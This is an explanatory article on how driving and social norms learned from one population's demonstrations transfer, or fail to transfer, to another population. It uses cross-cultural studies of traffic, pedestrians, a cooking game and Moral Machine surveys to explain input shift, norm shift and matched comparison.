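# Using behavior norms learned from one population in another: measuring, adapting and abstaining

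## What a learned norm is and how it depends on the demonstrators

Engineers increasingly use records of human behavior to teach machines how to act around people. Self-driving cars are the clearest example. Traffic law specifies where a car must stop and how fast it may go, but gives much less guidance on how long to hesitate at a busy junction or when to let another car merge. So developers collect recordings of human drivers and train software to act as those drivers did. The people in the recordings are the *demonstrators*, and the community they come from is the *home population*. The *norm model* is the part of the software that scores or selects actions by how acceptable they are to that community.

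The system learned what counts as good behavior among the demonstrators. This causes problems when someone wants to use it among a *target population* whose members drive, walk and yield differently. Some of what it learned, such as not hitting people, will hold anywhere, but some applies only in a particular country or city, and the recordings do not label which is which.

### Cloning, inferring and asking

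*Behavior cloning* is the most direct way to learn a norm from people. Developers record what demonstrators did in each situation and train a policy (a function from situations to actions) to do the same. For example, *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) includes a comparison policy that first clones drivers in 3,200 Singapore scenarios and then practices in simulation. A cloned policy does not represent why the demonstrators acted as they did, so its output is close to a guess in a situation unlike any in the recordings.

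*Inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the demonstrators were collecting some reward and searches for a reward function that explains their behavior. An agent then uses that function to plan its own actions. Because the agent has a reward function and not just a list of moves, it can act in situations the demonstrators never met.

A learned norm also reflects whatever was particular to its demonstrators. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, recruited 300 US adults, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Players could pass an onion to a neighbor with a worse kitchen, but doing so lowered their own score. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants 0.14. (The groups overlapped heavily, and the difference was statistically significant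 only in that round.) The researchers ran the same algorithm on each group's play and got two different reward functions. The one learned from Latino participants assigned a higher value to an onion lying on the bridge between the kitchens. Agents using the two reward functions continued to differ in six new kitchen layouts, and even in a task about donating money, once the researchers had linked "onion" to "resource" by hand. This is good evidence that a learned difference persists when an agent is used in a new setting, but no evidence that the difference is still accurate there. Nobody has tested whether the human groups would also differ in the donation task.

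Developers can also ask people for their judgments instead of observing their behavior. The best-known source of such *survey answers* is the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Labeled stories also supply judgments. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, trained their norm model on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant never does. Judgments can cover events too rare or too dangerous to record, but they still come from a particular community. Al Nahian and colleagues acknowledge that Gallant is an exemplary child of Western society at the time the comics were drawn.

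### The combined objective

A norm model on its own does not get a car across town. The agent also has a task, and a common way to join the two is to add them:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + w \cdot R_{\text{norm}}$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ rewards progress on the job, $R_{\text{norm}}$ rewards acceptable behavior and penalizes unacceptable behavior, and $w$ sets how much the norm counts relative to the task. With $w = 0$ the agent ignores the norm. The systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) found that many systems use a version of this design, adding an ethical reward to rewards for profit or efficiency.

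*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the result that, if at least one ethical policy exists, some value of $w$ makes every policy that maximizes the weighted sum ethically optimal. That value may still be hard to find. Al Nahian and colleagues warn that sums are hard to tune, because the two rewards may be on different scales and a compromise between them can fail at both. They tested other ways of combining the rewards in a simulated post office, where helping a customer lost the clerk points. Agents that multiplied the task reward by the norm score almost never helped. An agent that used the norm score to re-rank its possible actions helped far more often, and earned about 40% of the best task score observed.

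Norms are worth this trouble because they can help an AI coordinate with people. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 rounds of a game in which one person controls a pedestrian's speed, another a car's, and both want to cross first without colliding. They drew three principles from the successful rounds and built them into an AI player, which then scored nearly four times as much with human partners as a baseline strategy did.

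The weight $w$ sets only how strongly the norm counts. The norm itself, $R_{\text{norm}}$, comes from the demonstrators and reflects their home population. If the agent behaves oddly in a new population and the operator responds by raising $w$, the agent will follow the home norm more closely, which makes things worse if the home norm is the problem.

### Input shift and norm shift

Let $s$ be what the system observes and $a$ the action. Recordings from the home population show how often each $s$ comes up, $p(s)$, and what people do when it does, $p(a \mid s)$. Either distribution can change when the system is moved to another population.

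*Input shift* is a change in $p(s)$. The new place has situations that were rare or absent in training, such as heavy snow, streets full of motor scooters, or five-way junctions. What the home population would do in these situations might still be right, but the model was trained on few or no examples of it.

*Norm shift* is a change in the right action given the same observation. A model may have trained on many similar scenes and still be wrong, because it gives the answer that was correct in the population it learned from. In one respect this is worse than a failure caused by unfamiliar inputs, because a check for unfamiliar inputs won't detect it.

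Turning right on a red light is the standard example. Under New York State's *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1111*, a driver who has stopped at a steady red light may turn right after yielding, unless a sign forbids the turn. In a city of a million people or more, the driver must wait unless the city has adopted the general rule by local law. The correct action can therefore differ between a junction in Albany and one in Brooklyn, even if neither has a sign and the camera images are the same.

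In Germany, where traffic also drives on the right, a driver may turn right on red only where a sign with a green arrow hangs beside the light (Petitions Committee of the Deutscher Bundestag, 2024). In most of New York State, a driver may turn unless a sign forbids it. A model that learned in Albany to turn when there is no sign would therefore turn illegally in Berlin.

*GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026), a set of test questions for driving models, uses the same maneuver to contrast China and the United States, where it is often legal, with Japan, Britain and Singapore, where it generally is not. The comparison is imperfect because the last three countries drive on the left, so a right turn there crosses oncoming traffic and is a different maneuver. The two junctions in New York State are a better example.

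Whether a difference counts as norm shift also depends on what the system can observe. If $s$ includes the car's map position, Albany and Brooklyn are no longer the same observation, and the model could learn both rules if it is given examples or the text of the law for each. Without either for one of the cities, the car's position there is just an input value the model has never seen.

### What one recorded action mixes together

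A driver slows for a pedestrian at a marked crossing. The law may require it, or everyone in that town may do it and the pedestrian may have already stepped out expecting the driver to slow. The driver may also think a stranger's safety is worth a four-second delay. The recording shows only the falling speed, so a learning algorithm fits all of these causes at once. When moving a norm model to another population, it helps to distinguish four such causes.

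*Written law* covers speed limits, signals and rights of way. It changes at known borders, and anyone can look it up.

*Coordination conventions* are choices where it matters much more that people agree than which option they agree on. Neither side of the road is better to drive on, but a car that keeps to its home side in a country that uses the other risks a head-on collision. Governments usually write such conventions into law. They form a separate category because the target population's choice can be followed without first asking whether it is a good one.

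*Informal practice* is everything drivers and pedestrians expect of one another that no statute specifies, such as who yields in a narrow street, how close to follow, and how long a gap in traffic must be before entering it. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls this driving culture and notes that it goes beyond traffic regulations and sometimes conflicts with them.

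The size of the gap between cars that pedestrians accept is a good example, because researchers can hold the traffic fixed. Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan*, analyzed 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo who crossed the same virtual street in a headset, with cars arriving at 30 km/h. For people crossing alone with no zebra crossing, the median accepted gap was 6.5 seconds in both cities, but a quarter of accepted gaps were 4.5 seconds or shorter in Saarbrücken, compared with 5.5 seconds or shorter in Tokyo. The Tokyo participants also waited longer, a median of 12.7 seconds compared with 9.5. A sample from one city cannot represent a whole country, but neither the layout nor the density of the traffic can explain the difference.

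*Moral priorities* concern how much weight to give different parties' interests when they conflict. Ordinary driving reveals little about them because most drivers never have to choose whom to hit, so researchers use surveys or games instead.

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that shows what goes wrong when a system has only some of these ingredients or does not distinguish between them. A simulated car had to cross a junction where traffic from the north had priority, and its task reward favored speed. The demonstrators, also simulated, took 217 to 225 time steps (about 22 seconds) to cross. An agent with only the written rules obeyed them all and finished in about 150 steps, by accelerating so abruptly that it never had to wait. An agent with only the learned norms accelerated much like the demonstrators, but it also copied their speeding and failed to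 give way, finishing in about 160 steps. Its norm signal penalized an odd acceleration as much as a failure to yield, and the task reward outweighed both penalties. The researchers had switched off the simulator's safety rules for this agent, so the test shows what it would do if nothing stopped it. Their combined method, which treats the rules as fixed limits and the learned norms as preferences within them, finished in about 225 steps.

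### A worked example at a junction

Suppose an agent waits on a side road to enter a busy main road. Entering brings a reward of 1. Entering on a gap shorter than 4 seconds also brings a penalty of 2, because the home demonstrators hardly ever did it. In the combined objective, $R_{\text{task}} = 1$ for entering, $R_{\text{norm}} = -1$ for taking a short gap, and $w = 2$. The 4-second threshold is realistic. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) gives about 4 seconds as the usual threshold for merging from a side road and about 6 for crossing.

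A short gap is then worth $1 - 2 = -1$, waiting is worth 0, and a long gap is worth 1. The agent lets short gaps pass and takes the first long one. If each gap is long with probability $p$, independently of the others, the agent enters at gap number $1/p$ on average.

At home, half the gaps exceed 4 seconds, so the agent enters on average at the second gap. In the target city only 5% do, so it enters on average at the twentieth. If short gaps last 2.5 seconds each, the average wait rises from 2.5 seconds to about 48, although the agent's reward has not changed. More than a third of the time, the agent is still waiting after twenty gaps, because $0.95^{20}$ is about 0.36. Traffic engineers would expect the longer wait, since in *Congestion analysis of unsignalized intersections* (2018) the capacity of a side road depends on how the gaps on the main road are distributed.

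Suppose the learned reward also includes a small penalty for impatience, say 0.2 for every gap refused. An agent that refuses a short gap can expect to refuse $1/p$ gaps in all before it gets in, counting that one. At home, refusing is therefore worth $1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.6$, compared with $-1$ for barging in. In the target city, refusing is worth $1 - 0.2 \times 20 = -3$, so barging in is better. Trained on the same demonstrators, an agent that plans afresh with the learned reward will force its way into the first gap that comes, while a cloned policy with a fixed 4-second threshold will keep waiting.

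In the numbers so far, only the input has shifted, with long gaps becoming rare. If local drivers also wait for twenty gaps, the patient agent is behaving well and the city has a bad junction. But if local drivers enter on 3 seconds, and cars on the main road slow down to let them in, the right response to a 3-second gap has changed as well, which is norm shift. Distinguishing these cases requires observing local drivers, not just measuring the agent's waiting time.

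In some places, main-road drivers make room for vehicles that are joining. Troutbeck and Kako built a model of congested junctions around the observation that drivers with priority accept a slight delay to do this. *Influence of Priority Violations on Entry Capacity at Roundabouts* (2020) reports that, where traffic is a mix of vehicle types, such departures from strict priority are common enough to make the standard gap models ineffective.

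In the opposite move, an agent learns in a city where drivers enter on 3-second gaps and drivers on the main road slow for them. Its recordings show thousands of such entries and very few collisions, so the norm model attaches no penalty to them. The entries were safe partly because the other driver slowed down, which an entry threshold does not capture. Yang and colleagues measured how the two players' behavior fit together in their crossing game. They expressed each player's concern for the other as an angle, from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure altruism. In smooth crossings, the two angles soon added up to about 90°, with one player claiming the road and the other giving way. In collisions, the sum stayed below 90° because both players were claiming the road.

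Suppose an agent that learned from drivers who slow down is placed among drivers who do not, and that it needs 3.5 seconds to clear the lane. At home, the oncoming driver slows down and arrives after 4 seconds instead of 3, so the agent clears the lane with half a second to spare. In the target city, the oncoming car arrives after 3 seconds, when the agent still needs another half second. A car at 50 km/h covers about 7 meters in that time. This agent therefore risks a collision, whereas the one that moved from long gaps to short ones only held up the queue behind it.

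## Measuring how far two populations differ in behavior

Before adapting a norm model to a new population, a developer needs to know whether the two populations behave differently, and by how much. Comparing averages, the obvious method, can easily give the wrong answer.

Suppose drivers everywhere keep 2 seconds behind the car ahead in free-flowing traffic and 1 second in congestion. In one city, 80% of the recorded driving is in free-flowing traffic, so the average gap is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 seconds. In another city, only 20% of it is, so the average is 1.2 seconds. The averages differ only because the mix of traffic differs, since drivers in both cities follow the same norm. A developer who looks only at the averages will wrongly conclude that the second city has a more aggressive driving culture, and may retrain the car to follow more closely. The retrained car would then keep the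 wrong gap in both kinds of traffic.

A spurious difference of 0.6 seconds, produced by the traffic mix alone, is large compared with real differences. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) reports a mean gap of 1.42 seconds on highways, with the middle half of drivers between about 1.3 and 1.6. According to *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019), German police fine drivers for gaps below 0.9 seconds and Swedish police for gaps below 1 second, a difference of only 0.1 seconds.

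In the notation of the previous section, the average behavior of a population is

$$\bar a = \sum_s p(s)\, E[a \mid s]$$

where $E[a \mid s]$ is what people do on average in situation $s$. Only a change in $E[a \mid s]$ could be norm shift, but $\bar a$ moves when either term does.

The traffic mix can also hide a real difference. If drivers in a third city keep a gap of 1.7 seconds in free traffic and 0.8 seconds in congestion, and 80% of their driving is in free traffic, their average gap is 1.52 seconds. They follow more closely than drivers in the second city under both conditions, yet their average gap is longer.

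### Comparing matched situations

The remedy is to compare people who face the same situation. If there are only two traffic conditions, a table with one row for each is enough. But real recordings vary in speed, weather, road width and many other ways, and most combinations occur too rarely to compare separately.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, present a method for explaining why a prediction model gets worse in a new place. The same arithmetic works for comparing behavior. The analyst first trains a classifier to predict, from the situation alone, which population a record came from. Its predictions are confident for situations that are typical of one population and rare in the other, and uncertain for situations that both populations meet often. The analyst then reweights both sets of records toward the shared situations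 and compares what people did in them.

Suppose 80% of city A's traffic is free and 20% is congested, with gaps of 2 seconds in free traffic and 1 second in congestion. In city B, 20% is free and 80% is congested, with gaps of 1.8 and 0.9 seconds. The average gaps are 1.8 seconds in A and 1.08 in B, a raw difference of 0.72. Cai and colleagues' preferred weighting gives a shared mix of half free traffic and half congestion, under which A averages 1.5 seconds and B averages 1.35. The difference in behavior is 0.15 seconds, and the other 0.57 comes from the different traffic mixes.

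Reweighting works only for situations that both populations encounter. If one city has snow and the other never does, reweighting cannot show how drivers in the warm city would behave in snow.

It also works only for recorded features. Cai and colleagues list unrecorded factors and changes in measurement error among things that can look like a change in behavior. For following distance, the car behind can be one such factor. *The impact of the following vehicles behaviors on the car following behaviors* (2025) compares paired stretches of driving and finds that drivers kept a shorter gap to the car ahead when another car was tailgating them. If the recordings leave out the car behind, a city with more tailgating will seem to have a different norm even after matching on everything else.

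Whether the analyst should also match on tailgating depends on the purpose. Tailgating may be a local habit, so matching on it can hide part of the difference between two driving cultures. But a developer who wants to know what the car should do when someone tailgates it needs the matched comparison.

Some published measures involve no matching. Lu and colleagues, for example, compare three countries by the share of recorded highway trajectories that include a lane change. Ma and colleagues did use matching to build their driving benchmark. They looked for similar-looking scenes from six countries that call for different decisions. They defined 13 categories of such situations and kept a category only if the countries differ in what is legal, how strictly people comply, or road infrastructure. This is a sensible way to test whether a model knows about differences, but it can't be used to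 estimate how common they are, because it leaves out situations where countries agree.

### Giving both groups the same task

Researchers can also set up the same situation for both populations. *Comparison of Pedestrian Fundamental Diagram Across Cultures* (Chattaraj, Seyfried and Chakroborty, 2009) compares people walking in single file around a closed 17.3-meter corridor in Germany and in Kanpur, India. The corridor, the instructions and the numbers of walkers were the same in both countries.

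People walking alone averaged 1.27 meters per second in India and 1.24 in Germany, a difference well within chance. The two groups did differ when people walked with others. The researchers fitted a line, $h = a + bv$, where $h$ is the distance between one walker and the next and $v$ is walking speed. The minimum space $a$ was 0.22 meters in India and 0.36 in Germany, and the slope $b$ was 0.89 seconds in India and 1.04 in Germany. With 1 meter between walkers, the fitted speed is about 0.88 meters per second in India and 0.62 in Germany.

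But the Indian walkers were all men, while the German group was mixed, so gender could explain some of the difference. People walking in single file also affect one another's pace, but the significance tests treat each passage through the measured section as an independent observation and so understate the uncertainty.

*Properties of pedestrians walking in line* (2011) adds French data, with a slope of 0.75, and re-estimates the German slope as 1.01. On this measure, France is further from Germany than India is, even though France and Germany are neighbors. The researchers describe the cultural differences as weak.

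Giving two populations the same task doesn't isolate the effect of culture if something else also differs between the sites. In *Bi3*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had pairs of people build block towers while a robot crossed the same small workspace, with 17 pairs in Ann Arbor and 20 in Toulouse. The robot in Toulouse kept further from people and took less direct paths, but it weighed 227 kg, while the one in Ann Arbor weighed 24.5 kg. Stratton and colleagues accept that they cannot attribute the differences to either culture or the robot. Statistical adjustment can't separate the two because each site used only one robot, so both robots would have to be run at both sites.

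### The kitchen game in detail

The onion-sharing game from the previous section avoids that problem because both groups played it online with the same computer-controlled partner. Oliveira, Li and colleagues first reported the experiment in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), as an early demonstration that a machine could learn a group's values by watching its members. They published a fuller version in 2025.

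Each participant played three one-minute rounds. In the first and third, the participant had the kitchen with the nearby onions, and the partner called for help whenever it walked past the connecting bridge empty-handed. In the second, they swapped kitchens, and the partner shared onions with a random half of the participants.

How big is the first-round difference between the White participants' 0.14 shared onions per soup and the Latino participants' 0.24? The usual measure is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. The standard deviations were 0.21 and 0.28, or about 0.24 when pooled, so

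$$d \approx \frac{0.24 - 0.14}{0.24} \approx 0.4$$

which matches the 0.40 that Oliveira and colleagues report. If sharing followed a bell curve of the same width in each group, the two curves would overlap by 84%. A random Latino participant would share more than a random White participant 61% of the time. Someone who had to guess a player's group from their sharing would be right 58% of the time, assuming equal numbers from each group, when tossing a coin gives 50%. (These figures are approximate. Nobody can share fewer than zero onions, and both averages are close to zero, so the real curves are lopsided.)

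Most of the variation was therefore within the groups. The reported test statistic implies that group membership alone accounted for about 4% of the variance in sharing. Gender, age, race and political orientation together explained 8%, leaving 92% unexplained by those traits. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, which compares the examples that people in different countries give of particular values, also found more variation within countries than between them in most cases.

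A small average difference between populations can still matter when a machine deals with thousands of people. But a robot that used its user's ethnicity to decide how generous to be would be wrong about individuals nearly as often as one that ignored ethnicity.

The two groups also differed in gender. Men made up 48% of the Latino group and 22% of the White group, and men shared more than women. This mix affects the comparison just as the mix of roads did in the traffic example. The gender effect was twice the size of the group effect, although the group difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics. The raw averages probably overstate the cultural difference.

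Participants whose partner helped them in the second round shared about twice as much in the third as in the first, while those who got no help hardly changed. By the third round, the difference between the ethnic groups was no longer statistically significant. One minute of being helped can evidently shift this behavior a good deal, so a fair comparison has to match people on how they have just been treated. Participants also received the same pay however many soups they delivered, and Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that these low stakes may have exaggerated the group difference.

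#### From behavior to inferred rewards

The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning on each group's first-round play. They cut the recordings into 2,958 short traces, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it in the pot or on the bridge. Only 476 ended with sharing. They trained one reward function on the Latino traces and one on the White traces. As extremes for comparison, they trained another on only the sharing traces and another on only the non-sharing traces.

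To compare the four, they calculated a *sharing ratio*:

$$\text{sharing ratio} = \frac{\text{average reward per step while sharing an onion}}{\text{average reward per step while cooking with it}}$$

The rewards were first rescaled to a common range. A higher ratio means the learned reward function favors sharing more. The Latino-trained function had a higher ratio than the White-trained one, and both ratios fell between the two extremes.

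In the values that the researchers carried over to the donation task, having the resource oneself is worth 1. The other player having it is worth 0.27 under the Latino-trained function and 0.08 under the White-trained one. The inferred value is more than three times as high for the Latino group, although that group shared only 1.7 times as much. People's behavior is a better measure of how far two populations differ, because the size of an inferred reward also depends on the algorithm and its features. These rewards also reflect the imbalance between men and women, since the researchers trained on each group's traces without adjusting for it.

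The six new kitchen layouts changed how much effort sharing took. Sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking with it in three of them, more in two, and about the same number in one. The Latino-trained function had the higher sharing ratio in all six, but the researchers report no human play on these layouts to check the agents against.

Neither version of the study pairs a trained agent with human players, so it is unknown whether Latino players would get on better with the Latino-trained agent, or whether anyone would notice the difference. Many players might not, because the groups overlap so much.

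### Pedestrians at seven sites

Games and marked-out corridors are artificial. In *ACME*, Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead recorded people going about their day at eight sites in five countries: Germany, Japan, Singapore, Spain and the United States. They did this mainly to collect data for robots that move through crowds. At seven sites they also filmed pedestrians from above, which produced 43.5 hours of video and about 72,000 walking paths. The Spanish site had no overhead camera, so the comparisons of pedestrians cover only the other four countries.

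The researchers labeled each area by its layout and compared sites within the same layout. This is matched comparison, though a coarse one. The sites with enough data for each layout were:

| Layout | Germany | Japan | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open areas | Bonn | Keio, Miraikan | NUS | Michigan |
| Wide corridors | none | Miraikan | NUS | Carnegie Mellon, George Mason, Michigan |
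| Narrow corridors | none | Miraikan | NUS | Carnegie Mellon |

All of these are university campuses except Miraikan, a science museum in Japan. Each country has only one site with narrow corridors, so any difference between countries in that setting could equally be a difference between buildings.

Walking speed varied little between layouts at the same site. Marpally and colleagues conclude that culture and the general character of a location matter more than layout, but their data cannot separate culture from location. People walked faster in Bonn, where every location was outdoors, and at NUS, where many were. They walked more slowly at Keio, which was crowded, and at Miraikan, where visitors slow down to look at exhibits, as they would in a German museum. Filming in a German museum would test the effect of culture better than filming more hours at Miraikan.

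*Passing side* gives the clearest result. People in Germany and the United States mostly passed each other on the right, while people in Japan and Singapore tended to pass on the left, as they do when driving. The preference was weaker in the narrow corridors in Japan and Singapore. In wide corridors, the passing side was the same at all three American sites, and a museum setting seems unlikely to make people pass on the left. Passing side is a coordination convention, so a robot that learned it in Michigan would have to learn the opposite one in Singapore.

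*Personal space* is harder to interpret. The researchers measured how close each pair of moving pedestrians got, counting only pairs who came within 4 meters of each other. In open areas, the distance people kept in front of them was similar everywhere, though slightly shorter in Germany and slightly longer in the United States. People left less room at their sides in corridors than in the open. Marpally and colleagues warn against attributing much of the difference at the sides to culture, because two corridors with the same label can have different widths. Crowding is another problem, since people in a packed hall come close to each other whatever distance they prefer.

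Speeds and distances also depend on how each team converted video pixels into meters. Some teams laid a printed marker on the ground, others measured fixed points such as the corners of floor tiles, and the NUS team had to use markers that people held upright. Errors in that conversion could produce small differences between sites, but they are much less likely to change which side someone is recorded as passing on.

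### Counting people who cross on red

A field count of one well-defined act avoids much of this. For *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017) filmed pedestrians at three crossings with signals in Strasbourg, France, and four in Nagoya, Japan. All the sites had a 50 km/h speed limit and no pedestrian button. The researchers analyzed 5,445 instances of someone crossing, excluding tourists. People crossed against a red light in 41.9% of instances in Strasbourg and 2.1% in Nagoya.

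These rates include people who arrived on green and had no red light to ignore. Among those who arrived on red, 76.3% crossed against it in Strasbourg and 5.7% in Nagoya. Limiting the comparison to this group increases the difference between the cities from about 40 percentage points to 71, but reduces the ratio from 20 to 13. Part of the raw ratio was due to the timing of arrivals and lights, since the two sets of rates imply that about 55% of people in Strasbourg arrived on red, compared with 37% in Nagoya.

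The same issue affects another of the study's conclusions. In earlier work, the team found that people with nobody else nearby crossed on red 67% of the time in France and 6.9% in Japan. Pelé and colleagues compare these rates with this study's 41.9% and 2.1%, and infer that the presence of others strongly discourages rule-breaking. That inference is safe only if both sets of rates count people who arrived on green. If the earlier rates leave them out, the comparison should use 76.3% and 5.7%, and the effect in France disappears.

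People also crossed on red less often where there were more lanes, and one of the Nagoya sites had six. The researchers included the number of lanes in the same statistical model as country, age, gender and whether people were walking with someone. The difference between the countries remained very large.

A single observation also distinguishes these two populations much better than it did in the kitchen game. Given equal numbers of pedestrians from each city, someone who saw one arrive at a red light and guessed Strasbourg if the person crossed and Nagoya if the person waited would be right about 85% of the time. The corresponding figure for onions in the kitchen game was 58%. A car that had learned in Nagoya to predict that pedestrians wait for green would be wrong about three out of four people who reached a red light at the Strasbourg crossings.

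Even so, the study covers only one city in each country. Pelé and colleagues suggest repeating it elsewhere in France and Japan to see how much behavior varies within each. Until someone does, a developer planning to deploy a car in Lyon or Osaka should measure pedestrian behavior there before relying on either city's figure.

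## Reading cross-national surveys of moral dilemmas

Pelé and colleagues could count people crossing on red, but developers can learn little about moral priorities by watching ordinary traffic, so they have to rely on what people say a car should do. The Moral Machine website has gathered by far the largest collection of such answers.

### How the Moral Machine works

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analyzed 39.61 million decisions about what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. About 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made these decisions on a website. For each decision, a visitor saw two pictures, one in which the car stays on course and one in which it swerves. Each outcome kills one group and spares another, and visitors clicked on the one they thought the car should choose.

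Each group has one to five members, drawn from twenty characters that include a baby in a stroller, an elderly woman, an executive, a homeless person, a dog and a cat. The dilemmas vary in nine attributes. Six describe the groups: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, women or men, young or old, fit or large, and high or low social status. The other three describe the situation: whether sparing a group requires the car to swerve, whether the group is in the car or on the crossing, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. A session has thirteen dilemmas, two focused on each of the six group attributes and one entirely random. The site draws the situation at random for each dilemma, which makes about 26 million dilemmas possible.

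The random draws let researchers isolate the effect of one attribute. They take the share of cases in which people spared the group with that attribute, and subtract the share in which they spared the group with the opposite one. For age,

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old})$$

Suppose people answer 1,000 dilemmas about whether to save the young or the old. In 500 of them, the young survive if the car stays on course, and respondents save the young in 80% of these. In the other 500, the car must swerve to save the young, and respondents save them in 70%. Respondents therefore save the young 750 times and the old 250 times, so the effect of age is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

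The same answers give the effect of staying on course. Respondents chose to stay on course 400 times when doing so saved the young and 150 times when it saved the old, or 55% of the time overall, so the effect is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. If staying on course had always saved the young in the site's dilemmas, the measured effect of age would have been 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, and part of that would have been due to reluctance to swerve.

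The worldwide effects are 0.49 for age and 0.06 for staying on course. Because every dilemma has only two outcomes, an effect of $E$ means that people choose the favored outcome $(1 + E)/2$ of the time. For an effect of 0.49, that is about three times in four.

### What countries share and where they differ

The strongest worldwide preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues also calculated all nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The ranges below are approximate because they come from the scales on the researchers' plots of the countries.

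| Preference | Effect, lowest to highest country | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65% to 85% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| Young over old | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| Legal over illegal crossers | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63% to 73% |
| High over low status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60% to 75% |
| Fit over large | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53% to 63% |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50% to 65% |
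| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50% to 60% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50% to 55% |

For a given attribute, such as age, countries differ mostly in how strongly they favor one side, not in which side they favor. Even in the countries where the preference for the young is weakest, people save the young in about 70% of choices.

The researchers then grouped countries with similar preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan and Taiwan along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some places under French influence. Preferences for the young and for people of high status were weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had stronger preferences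 for women and fit people than the others did, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. The preference for people crossing legally was about equally strong in all three clusters, as was the preference for pedestrians over passengers.

These clusters are a poor guide to how much a norm model would have to change from one country to another. Before grouping the countries, Awad and colleagues rescaled the nine attributes so that countries varied equally on all of them. The preference for staying on course, where the highest and lowest countries differ by about 0.09, therefore counted as much as the preference for saving humans over pets, where they differ by about 0.4. The clusters also match known cultural regions only loosely. When the researchers made nine clusters and paired them with nine regions from a standard map of world cultures, the best pairing matched 54% of the countries,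 though random groupings did much worse. Spain is in the Western cluster with Canada, while its neighbor France is in the Southern cluster with Mexico.

National preferences do correlate with other things known about the countries. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, Awad and colleagues report these correlations:

- 0.50 between individualism (how far a culture emphasizes the individual over the group) and sparing more lives, and 0.43 between individualism and sparing the young
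- 0.41 between income inequality and sparing people of high status
- 0.30 between the rule of law and sparing pedestrians who cross legally
- 0.29 between women's health and survival relative to men's and sparing women

Random clicking would not produce this pattern, so the answers contain some real information about countries. But the relationships are modest. A one-standard-deviation rise in the rule of law goes with an increase of only 3.4 percentage points in sparing people who cross legally.

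### Who answered

The Moral Machine's participants were people who found the site, often because a friend had shared it, rather than a recruited sample. About 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues describe them as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to buy self-driving cars first. But the cars will also put other people at risk, such as an elderly pedestrian who has never heard of the site.

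To test how much this matters in the United States, the researchers sorted respondents by age, gender, income and education, then reweighted them to match census data. The estimates hardly changed, except for the preference for sparing pedestrians. That is reassuring about those four traits, but the method assumes, for example, that a 60-year-old woman who plays the game thinks like one who doesn't. The researchers did not repeat the test for the other 129 countries.

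The mix of respondents can also create what looks like a national difference. Awad and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why respondents in more unequal countries show a stronger preference for sparing people of high status. Wealthier people may be more overrepresented among respondents in those countries, and may favor characters like themselves. If so, poorer people there might not share the preference.

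Small samples are another problem. National samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 respondents. If 101 people each complete one session, the estimated effect of age comes from 202 dilemmas and has a margin of error of about ±0.12. That interval of 0.24 is about as wide as the whole spread between countries in the table. A developer with only that much data from a country cannot tell whether it ranks near the top or the bottom for how much its people care about age.

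### Three trolley problems in 42 countries

The Moral Machine site also hosted three classic problems with no self-driving car. In *Switch*, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. *Loop* is the same except that the side track leads back to the five, and the boxcar stops only because it hits the one person. In *Footbridge*, the only way to stop the boxcar is to push a large person off a bridge into its path.

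Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analyzed responses from 70,000 people who answered all three problems. On average across countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. An earlier project found a statistically significant difference between Switch and Loop in only 11 of 19 countries, but with much smaller samples.

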